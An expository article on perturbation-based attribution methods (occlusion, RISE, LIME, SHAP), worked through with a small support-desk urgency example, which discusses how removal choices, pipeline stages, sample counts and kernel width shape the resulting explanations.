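# Perturbation-based attribution (occlusion, LIME and SHAP) and its dependence on the whole pipeline

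## How perturbing an input can explain an output

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning system by changing parts of the input, running the system again on each changed version, and scoring each part by how the output changes. The best-known methods are occlusion, which removes one part at a time; LIME, which fits a simple model to the results of many random removals; and SHAP, which averages a part's effect over the combinations of other parts that might accompany it. All three were introduced between 2014 and 2017, when the systems being explained were usually image and table classifiers. They are still in everyday use. For example, *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), includes occlusion, LIME and a version of SHAP.

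Perturbation methods try to identify which parts of a particular input produced a particular output. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, illustrate this kind of explanation with a small neural network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one mix, the network predicted low strength. Low cement content and below-average age counted towards that prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. These scores came from a different technique, but perturbation methods also give one signed number per input variable for a single prediction. An engineer can use them to check whether the prediction rests on sensible factors. However, the scores show how slag affected the network's prediction, and only an experiment with real concrete could show how slag affects strength.

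Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind perturbation to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which is to remove one circumstance, keep the rest, and see whether the outcome changes. Psychologists call this a subtractive counterfactual. Someone explaining a model can run the altered case, whereas a historian can only imagine how events would have gone without some cause.

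### Eight scores for one message

Suppose a support desk uses software that gives each incoming message an urgency score between 0 and 1. One message gets 0.70. Only the words "refund" (A), "reimburse" (B) and "urgent" (C) affect its score.

Each of these words is a *feature*, a part of the input that receives its own score. Features might also be regions in a photograph or columns in a table of customer records. An *attribution* scores each feature by how much it contributed to one output. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the input, here the deletion of one or more words. The *baseline* is whatever replaces a removed feature, which can be an empty string for a deleted word and is often a grey patch for an image region.

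Two more terms come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a group of players might divide what they earn together. Here, the players are the features. A *coalition* is the set of features left in place in one perturbed input, and the *value function* v(S) gives the output when only the features in coalition S remain. For this message, v has eight values, one for each coalition.

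| Words left in place | Urgency score |
|---|---|
| none | v(none) = 0.10 |
| "refund" | v(A) = 0.50 |
| "reimburse" | v(B) = 0.50 |
| "urgent" | v(C) = 0.10 |
| "refund", "reimburse" | v(AB) = 0.50 |
| "refund", "urgent" | v(AC) = 0.70 |
| "reimburse", "urgent" | v(BC) = 0.70 |
| all three | v(ABC) = 0.70 |

Either money word alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50. Adding the other changes nothing, because the software treats them as interchangeable. "Urgent" has no effect on its own but adds 0.20 once a money word is present. Together the three words raise the score by 0.60, but because their effects depend on one another, there is no obvious way to divide that 0.60 among them.

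Filling in this table requires only *black-box access*, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model's weights (its learned internal numbers) or its gradients.

### Three choices behind every score

A table of coalition values must still be summarised to produce an explanation. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 published methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, can each be described by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to observe, and how to summarise the results.

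Most models need a value for every input and have no setting for "missing", so the user has to simulate removing a feature. Some methods insert zeros or another fixed value, some average the output over values drawn from other data, some blur part of an image, and a few train a separate model for every subset of features. Covert and colleagues consider a removal proper only if the output for the remaining features does not depend on the original values of the removed ones. Blurring fails this condition because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible. Even a removal that meets the condition tests only one way of simulating absence. Abhishek and Kamath (2022), in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, warn that a result holds for the exact subset and modification tested and need not carry over to others.

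The second choice is which output to watch. It can be the score for one message, as in the table, or the error of that score against a correct label, or the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. It can also be internal to the system, such as a hidden layer of a neural network. Covert and colleagues point out that the procedure need not involve machine learning. It works with any function that still returns an output when inputs are missing.

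Then comes the summary, and here the message shows how much depends on the rule. Take the word "urgent":

- Remove it from the full message, and the score falls by v(ABC) − v(AB) = 0.20.
- Add it to an empty message, and the score rises by v(C) − v(none) = 0.
- Average the four coalitions that contain it, and the result is (0.10 + 0.70 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.55.

So "urgent" is worth 0.20, 0 or 0.55, and all three values are calculated correctly. However, the averaging rule gives the other two words 0.60 each, so its scores total 1.75 for a message that scored 0.70. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, raise the same objection with a three-player game, where the players together earn 8 but the averages add up to 15.25. SHAP's rule, the Shapley value, avoids this because its scores add up to exactly the difference between the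 outputs for the full and empty inputs.

The three choices are independent of one another. In their lecture slides *Removal-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) compare occlusion with the permutation test, a seemingly unrelated technique. Occlusion, which comes from work on image networks, sets a region to zero and records the change in one prediction. The permutation test, which comes from work on random forests (models that combine many decision trees), shuffles the values of one feature and records the loss of accuracy over a dataset. Both remove a single feature at a time, so they share the summary rule, but they differ in how they remove the feature and which model behavior they measure. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of the three choices, 68 of which were new methods.

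This is also why different tools can give different explanations of the same output, a common complaint. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, hold the watched output fixed and trace all remaining disagreement to how inputs are removed and how the results are summarized. In one example, a model contains the term 3·X₁·X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. X₁ has zero effect when measured on its own, with X₂ averaged out, but gets the whole term when measured with everything else in place. The measured effect of "urgent" depends on the other inputs in much the same way.

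Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only so far as the methods share their settings. This is a sound warning against comparing scores from differently configured tools, but it is a little too strong if it extends to the summary rule. The gap between 0.20 and 0 for "urgent" exists only because the software combines the words instead of adding up separate contributions, so the gap is informative about the software. If each word had contributed a fixed amount, removing it and adding it would have given the same number.

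### Forward runs against a backward pass

Gradient-based attribution, the main alternative to perturbation, works backwards through the network to compute the slope of the output with respect to each feature. A single backward pass can score every feature, whereas perturbation needs at least one forward run for each. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) reports that perturbing one image pixel by pixel can take up to several hours. Perturbing larger patches is faster, but when Samek and colleagues timed methods on VGG-16, an older image network, occlusion in patches of 32 by 32 pixels gave 2.4 explanations per second, against 204 for a technique that needs one backward pass. Gradient methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces withhold, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes.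 Most also need the model to be differentiable, meaning that its output has a slope to compute. The two families also measure slightly different things, because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change and removing a feature is a large one. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with output 1 − e^(−5x) and an input of x = 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a plain gradient score greatly understates the feature's importance.

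### The model is one stage of a pipeline

Up to this point the support desk's software has been a single box. In practice a raw message passes through several steps before anyone acts on it. The whole sequence, from raw input to the output that a user receives, is a *pipeline*, and each step is a *stage*. For the urgency example it might run like this:

> raw message (**perturbation point**: delete words here) → clean the text → split it into words → encode the words as numbers → model → urgency score (**readout**: measure here) → rule that assigns the message to a queue

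The *perturbation point* is the place in the pipeline where the user changes features. The *readout* is both the place where the user measures the output and the number measured there. Both places can be elsewhere in the pipeline. *SETA* (2026), a framework for finding the faulty component in a system of several models, allows perturbations of the original input, such as covering part of an image, and of the intermediate data that one component passes to another. Many current systems have far more stages than this one. *QUIVER* (2026) describes chains of language-model calls with parallel branches and conditional loops as the dominant design for AI applications in production. In such a system, a small early change can send the computation down a different branch.

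The stages before the model can affect an output as much as the model does. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of software that detects machine-written Russian text, removed the symbols that mark bold text from one document. All six detection models that could be applied to the document changed their verdict from "machine" to "human", and the probability of machine authorship fell from between 0.97 and 1.00 to between 0.03 and 0.23. The full cleaned text, 14,485 characters long, was identical before and after, so comparing only that text would have shown no difference between the two inputs. An earlier stage had treated bold lines as headings. Without the symbols, it counted them as ordinary prose, so the models received different numbers.

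Preprocessing can also change an explanation while barely affecting the model's performance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME scores with and without a stage that sorts numerical values into bins. A standard measure of the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.004, but for most individual cases the attributions changed by more than the explainers' own random variation. The study leaves open whether this is a fault in the explanations or a correct response to a changed input, since the answer depends on what the user wanted explained. A score for "age" computed from raw ages measures something different from one computed from age bands, and a reader can't tell which is reported without knowing the stage at which the input was perturbed.

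The pipeline also affects how long an attribution takes to compute. A *pipeline run* is one execution from the perturbation point to the readout, including every stage in between, not just the model. The eight numbers in the table require eight pipeline runs. Since each feature is either in or out, n features have $2^n$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten words and 1,048,576 for twenty. At one second per run, the full table for a twenty-word message would take about twelve days. It would take even longer if the user removed a word by averaging over many substitutes, because each coalition would then need several runs. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Occlusion needs only 21 runs for twenty words, one for the intact message and one for each deletion, while LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP usually work from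 a sample of the coalitions.

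## Occlusion and random masking

Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. If f(x) is the output for the intact input, the score of feature i is

> f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive score means that the feature supported the output, and a negative score means that it held the output down. With text, the user deletes one word at a time. The same rule, often called leave-one-out, can also score the sentences or documents in a language model's prompt. With an image, the procedure is:

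1. Run the intact image and record the output, for example the probability of "dog".
2. Cover a square patch in one corner, usually with grey or black, and run the image again.
3. Record the drop, slide the patch along by a fixed number of pixels (the *stride*) and repeat until the patch has crossed the whole image.
4. Give each pixel the average drop over all the patches that covered it, and draw the result as a heat map.

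Zeiler and Fergus (2013, formally published in 2014) used this procedure in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to test whether an image network finds the object in a photograph or guesses from the surroundings. They slid a grey square over three test photographs and ran an eight-layer network at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

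Zeiler and Fergus also used a second readout, the activity of one group of units in the network's fifth layer, and it did not always agree with the class probability. In a photograph of a car, the units responded most to the text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. They concluded that the network was locating objects. Three photographs are weak evidence that it does so in general, but they do show that the same occlusions can give different heat maps for different readouts.

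### Patch size, stride and cost

Each position of the patch requires one pipeline run. A patch K pixels wide, moved s pixels at a time over an image W pixels wide, has (W − K)/s + 1 positions in each row and the square of that number in all. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a 16-pixel patch with a stride of 8. On an image 224 pixels wide, this requires 27² = 729 runs, while a stride of one pixel would require 43,681.

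Patches overlap when the stride is smaller than the patch. With a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 8, four patches cover each pixel away from the edges. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) chose a 50-pixel patch and a 10-pixel stride in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, so 25 patches cover each such pixel. Overlap makes the map smoother, but each drop in the model's output is still measured for a whole patch, so the map can look much more detailed than the measurements justify.

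Patch size matters more, because it determines what the test can detect. *SAM* (2020), a study of how settings affect attribution, placed a tennis ball on a plain background. When the patch was much smaller than the ball, the heat map was nearly blank, since enough of the ball stayed visible. The highlighted region grew with the patch, because a large patch overlaps the ball from many positions. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise found that only larger patches picked out the main subject of a photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That width suited its images, but the right size depends on the size of whatever the network is using, which the user doesn't know in advance.

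### Redundant features and features that act together

For the support-desk message, occlusion needs only four of the eight values in the table:

- "refund": v(ABC) − v(BC) = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0
- "reimburse": v(ABC) − v(AC) = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0
- "urgent": v(ABC) − v(AB) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

The two zeros are correct for single-word deletions, since removing either synonym leaves the other in place and the score doesn't change. Deleting both lowers the score by 0.60. "Urgent" has no effect without a money word, although a reader might conclude from the zeros that the software responds to urgency and ignores requests for money.

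Whenever either of two features is enough on its own, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an example of this problem in finance, where leave-one-out assigns none of the performance to either of two features.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves what an occlusion score contains: the feature's own effect, plus the whole of every interaction that it takes part in. An interaction is the part of the output that appears only when certain features are present together, after subtracting their separate effects and any smaller interactions among them. The 0.60 that the three words add breaks down like this:

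| Effect | Size | Occlusion counts it for |
|---|---|---|
| "refund" alone | 0.40 | "refund" |
| "reimburse" alone | 0.40 | "reimburse" |
| "urgent" alone | 0 | "urgent" |
| "refund" with "reimburse" | −0.40 | both |
| "refund" with "urgent" | 0.20 | both |
| "reimburse" with "urgent" | 0.20 | both |
| all three together | −0.20 | all three |

For "refund", the sum is 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The −0.40 in the fourth row is the redundancy between the two synonyms. Occlusion counts it in full for each synonym, which cancels what each contributes alone.

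Occlusion instead overcounts the effect of features that act only together. If two words raised a score by 0.60 when both were present but had no effect separately, deleting either would lose the whole 0.60, so their occlusion scores would total 1.20. The overcount is smaller for a message containing only "refund" and "urgent". Their occlusion scores are 0.60 and 0.20, which total 0.80 even though the two words together raise the model's score by 0.60, because the interaction between them is counted twice. Occlusion scores can therefore add up to too little or too much.

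Redundancy is common in images. Klotz and colleagues studied satellite photographs, where one type of land can fill most of the frame. In one example, covering part of some farmland with a black patch raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, and with most of the image covered, the probability was still 0.38. Redundancy explains why the first patch caused no drop, but not why the probability rose. Klotz and colleagues attribute the rise to the black patch itself, an input unlike anything in the training data.

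Searching for a small region that preserves the output, instead of removing one part at a time, can miss other regions that would also be sufficient. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the full output. Extremal perturbation, which does this kind of search, usually marked only one of them. Most of the other methods marked both, but some of them also marked patches that had no effect, so marking both did not prove that a method had divided the credit properly.

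Gevaert and Saeys contrast occlusion with leave-one-covariate-out, which trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' performance. This measures how useful the feature is for training models of that type, whereas occlusion describes one existing model. Suppose two table columns carry the same information and the model relies on the first. Occluding that column changes the output a great deal, but a model retrained without it would use the second.

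Deleting words in pairs would reveal the effect of "refund" and "reimburse", but a twenty-word message would need 190 extra runs. Pairwise deletion would still fail if the message contained a third synonym.

### RISE: many random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of an image at once, in random combinations. For each mask, they draw a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are visible or hidden with equal probability, enlarge it with soft edges to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They then multiply the image by the mask and record the output. After N masks, the importance of pixel λ is

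$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda)$$

Here f(I ⊙ M_k) is the output for the image under mask k, M_k(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ under that mask, from 0 to 1, and E[M] is the average visibility. Each mask is weighted by the output it produces, so pixels that are often visible when the output is high get high scores. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and avoids pixel-sized speckle, which can itself disturb a network's output.

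Covert and colleagues show that, if the masks' soft edges are ignored, a pixel's RISE score is the model's mean output when that pixel is visible. This is the averaging rule that gave "refund" and "reimburse" 0.60 each and "urgent" 0.55. The synonyms no longer lose their credit, because half of the coalitions that contain one of them lack the other. However, a word with no effect, such as "hello", would score 0.475, the mean of all eight values in the table. A high RISE score therefore doesn't by itself mean that a feature matters, because only the differences between scores are informative.

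Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods using two tests. The deletion test hides pixels from most to least important and averages the class probability along the way, so a lower result is better. The insertion test reveals pixels in the same order, so a higher result is better. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the results were:

| Method | Runs per image | Deletion | Insertion |
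|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 64 pixels, stride 8 | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM (uses gradients) | one backward pass | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE won both tests, but with eight times as many runs as LIME and eighteen times as many as the sliding window. The table doesn't separate the benefit of random masks from the effects of extra runs or a large window. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of eight vision models, used different settings and a different test, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. On ResNet-50, RISE passed for 82% of images, against 95% for occlusion and 94% for LIME. The ranking by speed changed too. Averaged over the eight models, an explanation took 11.0 seconds with occlusion, 1.5 with LIME, 0.67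 with RISE and 0.03 with Grad-CAM. A user can't assume that occlusion is faster than RISE without knowing the stride and the number of masks.

Too few masks make the result unreliable. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, compared RISE maps made from independent sets of masks in only nine cases. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so even a thousand runs left visible differences between maps of the same forecast. Finer masks do not reliably improve poor maps either. When *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) refined the grid from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, deletion results got worse for all four networks tested, though the finer grid was tested on fewer images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and stride of the masks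 alongside a RISE map.

### Which settings matter most

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took these methods apart to find out which of their components affect the result. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three older image networks, which took close to a billion model runs. The combinations varied in five ways:

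- how to divide the image: a 7 × 7 grid, or about 49 *superpixels*, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours
- which segments to hide in each run
- how many runs to make
- which formula turns the outputs into scores
- whether all pixels in a segment share one score, or the scores blend smoothly between segments

Each explanation's grade is the average class probability as pixels are hidden from least to most important, minus the same average for the reverse order, so higher is better. The table gives average grades, in percentage points, for four formulas. PDA (Prediction Difference Analysis) is the full output minus the average output when a segment is hidden. It shares a column with RISE because the two had the same average grade in every row shown.

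| Segments hidden | Runs | LIME | SHAP | PDA and RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (occlusion) | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All but one | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

In most rows, the formula hardly affects the grade, probably because the grade depends only on the order of the words' scores. For the support-desk message, PDA would give the words 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and RISE gives them 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, which is the same order. The formula does matter with 50 random runs, where LIME and SHAP do badly, probably because both must estimate about 50 unknown numbers from 50 results.

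The choice of segments to hide and the number of runs had the largest effects. Even with SHAP's formula, random hiding beat the scheme modelled on SHAP's usual sampling, by 24.0 to 18.8 at the largest sample size.

The effects named in the title are real but smaller. With one score per segment, switching from the grid to superpixels added 2.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the formula. Smooth scores added 1.6 to 2.1 points on a grid with the same type of mask, but only 0.5 to 0.8 with superpixels. The best and worst of the four formulas differed by about 1 point, so with superpixels, smoothing mattered less than the choice of formula. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that their grade may not reflect how useful an explanation is to people.

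A later test supports the finding about segmentation but not a general preference for superpixels. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, applied LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents, changing only how they divided the page. With SLIC, the superpixel method that Pihlgren and Främling used, the region rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.79. A plain 4 × 4 grid reached 0.98, and boxes drawn around each piece of text reached 0.93. Part of this advantage comes from having fewer regions to score, since finer grids were less consistent. The text boxes did best on deletion and insertion. Because the study used only LIME, it can't show whether segmentation matters more than the formula.

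The choice of regions also determined whether the explanations exposed a known flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that give away their category, and networks learn to classify by the code instead of the content. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes as regions, the code ranked as the most important region on 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages and had an average rank of about 39 on the other 10, because the superpixels had merged the small code with the blank paper around it. The text boxes came from a separate text-recognition program, so a code that the program missed would have had no box of its own.

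## LIME, a simple model fitted around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts much as RISE does, by hiding random combinations of an input's features and running the pipeline on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs. This model, called a *surrogate*, imitates the pipeline near that input, and its coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reasoned in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a classifier too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear around one input.

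### From random coalitions to coefficients

To explain an input x, LIME takes six steps:

1. Divide x into components that a person can recognise, such as words or superpixels. These are the features, even if the classifier itself works on something less readable.
2. Draw N random coalitions. Each is a list z′ of ones (present) and zeros (absent), and z is the input it produces once the absent words are deleted or the absent segments greyed out.
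3. Run the pipeline on every z and record the output f(z). These outputs are the labels from which the surrogate learns.
4. Give each sample the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the *kernel width*. If D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, D² is simply the number of hidden features.
5. Choose K features with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero.
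6. Fit a linear model to those K features by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a single objective:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here G is the set of candidate surrogates, which are linear models. The sum measures the squared differences between the pipeline's outputs and the surrogate's, with more weight on samples closer to the input. The last term, Ω(g), is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME uses the lasso to choose them approximately.

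This surrogate cannot represent some kinds of model behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no list of present and absent segments can describe it.

The LIME package differs from the 2016 description. According to its documentation, the default for the final fit is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. To choose features, the package by default adds them one at a time if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the highest weights, though the user can select the lasso instead.

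For tables, the LIME package needs training data, or statistics about it, as well as black-box access to the model. By default, it sorts each numerical column into quartiles, so a coefficient applies to a range such as "age is between 30 and 45" rather than to age itself. It draws new values around the average of the training data instead of around the row being explained, so the explanation is local only because samples closer to that row get more weight.

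With text, the word-encoding stage also affects the labels. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies pipelines that use TF-IDF, an encoding that gives each word a number based on its frequency in the document and its rarity elsewhere, then rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length. Deleting one word therefore changes the numbers for all the remaining words. LIME records the combined effect, which the user sees as the effect of the deleted word.

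### The support-desk message again

For the message with "refund", "reimburse" and "urgent", there are only eight coalitions, so random sampling is unnecessary. With equal weights and all three features kept, the best linear fit is

> urgency ≈ 0.15 + 0.25 × "refund" + 0.25 × "reimburse" + 0.15 × "urgent"

Each coefficient is the average output with the word present minus the average output with it absent. For "refund", this is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. LIME gives credit to the synonyms, as RISE did, whereas occlusion scored them at zero.

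The surrogate predicts 0.80 for the full message, whose true score is 0.70. It does worse on "urgent" alone, predicting 0.30 when the software gives 0.10. A linear model must assign "urgent" the same effect whether or not a money word is present, so it cannot match all eight scores. Its R², a common measure of fit, is 0.68, meaning that it reproduces 68% of the variation in the outputs.

A narrower kernel makes the surrogate more accurate near the full message by letting it be less accurate elsewhere. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that, when D² counts the hidden features, weighting the samples is equivalent to keeping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This makes it easy to calculate the fit at any width:

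| Effect of each deleted word on a sample's weight | "refund" | "reimburse" | "urgent" | Prediction for full message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Halves it | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Cuts it to a ninth | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Narrowest possible kernel | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The last row contains the occlusion scores. As the kernel narrows, only the full message and the three single-word deletions still count, and LIME loses its advantage with synonyms. "Urgent" moves from last place to first, although neither the software nor the message has changed. All four rows are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a user who sees only the coefficients can't tell which one was measured. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such choices alongside the scores.

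### What the 2016 experiments tested

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked LIME on classifiers they could interpret directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative, limiting each classifier to at most ten words per review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews, using 15,000 samples per review and explanations of up to ten words. Removing words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

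This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in simple models. Recall only counts which words appear, so it provides little evidence about whether the coefficients have the right size or sign. The test also requires knowing which words are relevant, and we don't know that for a large neural network.

Later theory supports the result for simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough samples, a word's LIME coefficient in a linear text model is approximately the model's own coefficient times the word's TF-IDF value. For small decision trees, the words that determine the outcome get large coefficients. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that columns the model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. A coefficient's size is harder to interpret. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that it depends on the kernel width as well as on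 the model, and advises against reading much into its exact value.

The best-known experiment used a classifier that was bad on purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations:

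| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large and probably reflects the explanations, which marked the snow directly. But no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and the two mistakes were already a strong hint. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad or only make them more suspicious. This kind of flaw also suits LIME, because snow occupies its own segments of the picture.

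Another of the 2016 experiments compared a flawed classifier with a better one. Both sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on incidental words such as "Posting". The second, trained after people had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the web pages. Online workers with no training in machine learning saw LIME's explanations of both and usually picked the second, despite its lower score on the standard test. They also usually picked it when the explanations came from a simpler word-removal method, though less often than with LIME.

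### Different samples, different explanations

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) identifies this instability as the most common criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical but doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, used LIME to explain one prediction of a breast-cancer classifier 100 times, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three of the 30 features appeared in every explanation. The explanations were less consistent for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For two patients, the average *Jaccard index* of the top five features was 0.26 and 0.18. This index is the number of features two explanations share divided by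 the number that appear in either, so two runs typically shared only one or two of their five features.

Their fix, S-LIME, adjusts the number of samples. Each time it selects a feature, it tests whether the best candidate is reliably ahead of the second best. If not, it estimates how many samples would be enough to tell them apart, draws that many and starts again. The Jaccard index for the two patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78. However, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples here, a hundred times as many as plain LIME, and each sample requires a pipeline run. At one second per run, that would take more than a day. The method needs an upper limit because no number of samples can separate two equally important features.

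Users under time pressure tend to use fewer samples. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that running the model takes up most of the time needed for an explanation, so running it less often is the effective way to save time, but this makes the explanations less consistent. BayLIME replaces the ordinary regression with a Bayesian one, which can draw on prior knowledge about the features as well as on the samples.

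Tan and colleagues trace much of the instability in image explanations to the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected weighting to protect LIME from sampling noise, but a narrow kernel can give nearly all samples negligible weight. With 20 segments and a kernel width of σ = 0.25, hiding one segment reduces a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding half of them reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most random samples hide about half the segments, so their errors add almost nothing to the objective. The ridge penalty then dominates and shrinks the coefficients towards zero. In tests on 100 photographs at this kernel width, the top 20 segments from different runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, and the surrogate's R² was close to zero.

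This collapse depends on how the tool measures distance. The package documentation lists cosine distance as the default for images, and this distance cannot exceed 1 here. The text version also uses cosine distance, and a sample with half its words deleted still has about half the weight of the original. The same width of 0.25 can therefore produce a nearly useless fit in one tool and a reasonable fit in another.

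Tan and colleagues' repair, GLIME, draws nearby samples more often and gives every sample equal weight. They report stable explanations at σ = 0.25 with only 200 to 400 samples. But for the version of GLIME that is mathematically equivalent to LIME, the published formula implies that each segment is hidden only about once in nine million draws at that σ, so a few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the intact image. The explanations would then be stable across runs but could not show which segments matter. The approach makes more sense at larger σ, where the samples do contain deletions and GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME for comparable stability.

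### Choosing the kernel width

More samples bring LIME closer to a fixed answer, but the kernel width determines what that answer is. In one text example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default width for text is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. For tables, the default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

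Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a wine classifier at several widths in *S-LIME*, a separate work whose method shares the name. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines they examined closely, the surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the classifier's output. These results are hard to reconcile with LIME's basic premise that a simple model fits better the closer it stays to the input.

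*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) did find the expected pattern in a one-variable example, where narrower kernels gave a closer fit and wider ones gave more stable coefficients. Part of the difference may come from the ridge penalty, which badly distorted Visani and colleagues' fit when the kernel was narrow. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because it exists to deal with noisy data and LIME's labels are the model's exact outputs. This assumes that the pipeline always returns the same output for the same input; if outputs vary from run to run, the labels are noisy.

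Both groups propose a repair. In OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum quality of fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. For two people in a medical dataset, the search took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. The resulting explanations differed plausibly. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk of death by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. OptiLIME makes the trade-off explicit, but the user still has to decide how good the fit must be.

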